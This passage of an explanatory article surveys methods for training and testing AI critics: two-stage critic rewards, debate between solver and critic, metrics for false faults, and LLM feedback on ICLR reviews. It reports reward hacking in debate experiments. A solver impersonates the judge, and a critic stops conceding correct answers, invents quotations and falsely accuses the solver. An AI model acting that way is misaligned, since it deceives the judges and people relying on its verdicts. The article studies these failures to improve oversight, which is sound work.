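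Each of these rewards made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers but worse at judging the other kind. The researchers therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, they rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts. In the second, the reward was 1 for a correct revised answer plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting from what the critic had learned in the first stage.

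On competition mathematics, a small Qwen model answered 36.9% of problems correctly alone, 46.1% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The critics differed much more in their verdicts, which were correct 69% of the time for the CTRL critic and 83% for the two-stage critic. When the researchers put the lopsided reward back into the second stage, verdict accuracy fell only to 82%. So a reward that had made one critic aggressive did little harm to a critic that could already tell correct answers from incorrect ones and was still rewarded for doing so.

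*RefCritic* (2025) likewise rewards the critic for both the verdict and the improvement. All these methods need a reference answer or a set of tests, so they work mainly with mathematics and code.

### Letting another model contest the criticism

When developers have no reference answer, they could let two models argue and have a third decide who is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind. A solver answered a mathematics problem, a critic commented, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

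With debate, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw no criticism and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the true answers. Accuracy also held up better with debate. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by writing remarks that appeared to come from the judge, and its accuracy then declined.

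The critic's own behaviour is less encouraging. It was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It behaved the same way when prompted to make the strongest case against the solver.

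This happens because a critic that endorses a correct solution helps the solver win every vote and earns no reward, while one that quibbles occasionally wins a vote or two. This is like training the critic only on faulty work, regardless of any instructions about honesty in the prompt.

The critic became more theatrical when the judge was easier to fool. With no limit on length, its comments grew until it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though at 150 words the critic still used bold type and emphatic language. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and made it answer in under fifty words, the critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals.

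Training clearly can produce showy, false criticism when the judge can't check it. But in this game the critic earns reward only by defeating the solver, whereas in preference training a rater can choose a critique that approves of the answer.

Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it was with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. However, the solver too used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

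The critic learned to judge solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct verdicts, so its ability was not the main obstacle. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies two conditions for debate to help without further training. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must verify the critic's claims rather than take them on trust. Debate improved judgement in three of the five pairings tested and made no difference in the other two.

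Developers may not need to train the critic to win. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that selecting the solver's best answers against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both sides. A fixed critic cannot learn to win by quibbling. However, Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that fixed critics did no better than having no critic, so it remains unclear whether a fixed critic is enough.

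### A test for any critic

Developers need a test that a critic can't pass just by raising more or fewer objections. Such a test is hard to build because, as *CodeReviewBench* (2026) points out, review comments can't come with tests the way programs can. Developers also can't rely on programmers to expose bad comments, since no person did anything further on more than half of the proposed code changes that bots had reviewed.

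A fair test would measure six things separately.

| Measure | Material | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | Work with known faults | Share of the known faults that the critic correctly explains |
| False faults | Faulty and sound work | Claims per piece that turn out to be untrue |
| False rejection rate | Sound work | Share that the critic calls seriously faulty |
| Nitpicks | Faulty and sound work | True but trivial claims that the critic presents as important |
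| Harshness | Comments that report the same fault | How contemptuous the wording is, compared with a plain statement of that fault |
| Severity | Work that several people have scored | Average difference between the critic's marks and theirs |

Each sound piece of work should be paired with a faulty version that is otherwise identical. About 400 sound pieces are enough to roughly estimate the false rejection rate. If the critic rejects 20 of them, or 5%, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 8%. The prompt should be neutral and hide what the user thinks of the work, and the critic should have the same information as a human reviewer.

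A single accuracy score would hide much of this because it can conceal which way a judge errs. For that reason, *When does debate help a weak judge* scores verdicts on correct and incorrect answers separately.

To measure a critic's tone, readers should compare only comments that make the same point, as in the matched-pair experiment on reward models. This comparison shows whether the critic writes with contempt, whereas the experiment would show whether judges reward it. Severity can be measured with the anchor works used to correct an essay grader's marks, since they can also show how low those marks are.

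Another check is to edit the work and see whether the criticism changes. *CIVER* (2026) trains a code reviewer to become less confident in a complaint when someone removes the alleged defect, and to stay equally confident after an unrelated edit. Any critic can be tested in a similar way. A complaint about overflow in the binary search should disappear once the code calculates the midpoint safely, but remain if someone only renames the array. A critic that complains about overflow in the original and both edited versions is probably repeating a stock phrase.

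### When the critic that finds more is the worse choice

A critic that catches more faults isn't better if it also gives too many false warnings. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares code reviewers against 1,505 reference comments. Its own system had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%. Claude Code, running either Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, had a higher recall of 23% to 29%, but its precision was only 7% to 8%.

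Suppose a cautious reviewer and an aggressive one both review code with 1,000 real faults. The cautious reviewer has 32% precision and 16% recall, while the aggressive one has 8% precision and 25% recall. As in the earlier invented example, each caught fault saves 60 minutes and takes 5 minutes to check.

| | Cautious reviewer | Aggressive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 160 | 250 |
| False alarms | 340 | 2,875 |
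| Net time saved if a false alarm costs 15 minutes | 62 hours | −490 hours |
| Net time saved if a false alarm costs 1 minute | 141 hours | 181 hours |

The aggressive reviewer catches 90 more faults, worth 55 minutes each after checking, and raises 2,535 more false alarms. The order reverses where these balance:

```
90 × 55 / 2,535 = 1.95 minutes per false alarm
```

The aggressive reviewer is the better choice if a programmer can dismiss a false alarm in less than about two minutes; otherwise, the cautious one is. At 15 minutes per false alarm, the aggressive reviewer would be better only if each caught fault saved more than about seven hours, which is plausible for software that controls a medical device but not for most websites.

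The calculation treats every comment that matches nothing in the reference as a false alarm. If more than about 19% of both reviewers' apparent false alarms were real faults of the usual value, the aggressive reviewer would still come out ahead at 15 minutes each. Trębacz and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave OpenAI's reviewer more time to think. Their test contained only bugs people had already found, so it couldn't show whether new findings were correct. Someone has to check at least a sample of the unmatched comments before choosing between two critics.

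### A critic of human reviewers

The largest trial of a critic that could decline to comment took place at ICLR in 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which commented on referees' reviews before the papers' authors saw them. It looked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Only the referee and the conference organisers could see its comments, and the referee could ignore them.

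The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5 in five roles. Two copies drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking ones, and a fifth put the rest in a standard format. Automated tests then checked that the comments were constructive, were addressed to the referee, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. If a set of comments failed, the system retried once and then stopped.

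None of these four tests checked whether a comment was true. For that, the researchers relied on the earlier filtering and on a rule that the system could report a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage of the paper. As a result, the system rarely reported misunderstandings and mostly asked referees to be more specific, a request that is almost never false but can easily be unnecessary.

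The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 alone. The system classified 2,692 of the selected reviews, or 12%, as needing no comment. It is hard to say whether 12% is too few, because the researchers had refined the system on 50 reviews they considered poor and so had no measure of how often it would criticize a good one.

Referees revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. This probably overstates the benefit, because the sample included only reviews in which referees had adopted most of the suggestions. Revised reviews also gained 80 words on average, and the extra length alone may have made them seem better, as it did in Goldberg and colleagues' padding experiment.

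The feedback did not significantly affect the average change in referees' scores. Acceptance rates also did not differ significantly, at 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none. At least in this case, more specific criticism didn't lead to more severe verdicts.

### Criticism that nobody can verify

No test can prove that a paper lacks novelty or that a story's style is stale, but parts of such a criticism can be checked. A critic that calls a paper unoriginal can name the earlier work and the result the two share, and a reader can check whether that result appears in both. A reward could give some credit for a correct comparison and none for the accusation alone. How important the overlap is would still be a matter of opinion.

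Checklists can make the reward more consistent, but they don't remove the incentive to say too much. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a code reviewer for covering a list of points drawn from the code change, because an LLM judge's free-form opinion would be easier to exploit. The researchers warn that longer comments are likely to satisfy more items. A reward model could likewise gain by making extra points when its reward counted only recall.

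For matters of taste, the critic could predict how readers will react instead of announcing a verdict. Suppose 30% of a story's intended readers would find its style stale. The critic states the probability that a reader chosen at random will think so, and its penalty is the squared difference between that number and what the reader says, counting "stale" as 1 and "not stale" as 0. The average penalty for saying 90% is

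```
0.3 × (0.9 - 1)² + 0.7 × (0.9 - 0)² = 0.57
```

An honest answer of 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible, so exaggerating raises the critic's average penalty even though no reader is wrong. The readers must give their opinions before they see the critique, since a confident attack might otherwise persuade them. The method can't correct a bias that the readers share. If they all mistake long sentences for good style, the critic will learn to predict that mistake.

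Debate looks less promising for these questions. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when the subject has no objective answer, and their critic made misleading claims even about arithmetic, where answers are objective.

We can also test a criticism of style by whether it helps the author improve the piece. The author revises the piece using the critique, and readers who haven't seen the critique choose between the old version and the new one. The author should also make a second revision without the critique, because people often improve their work just by returning to it. All the versions should be about the same length. If readers like the two revisions equally, the critique added nothing, even if it sounded perceptive.
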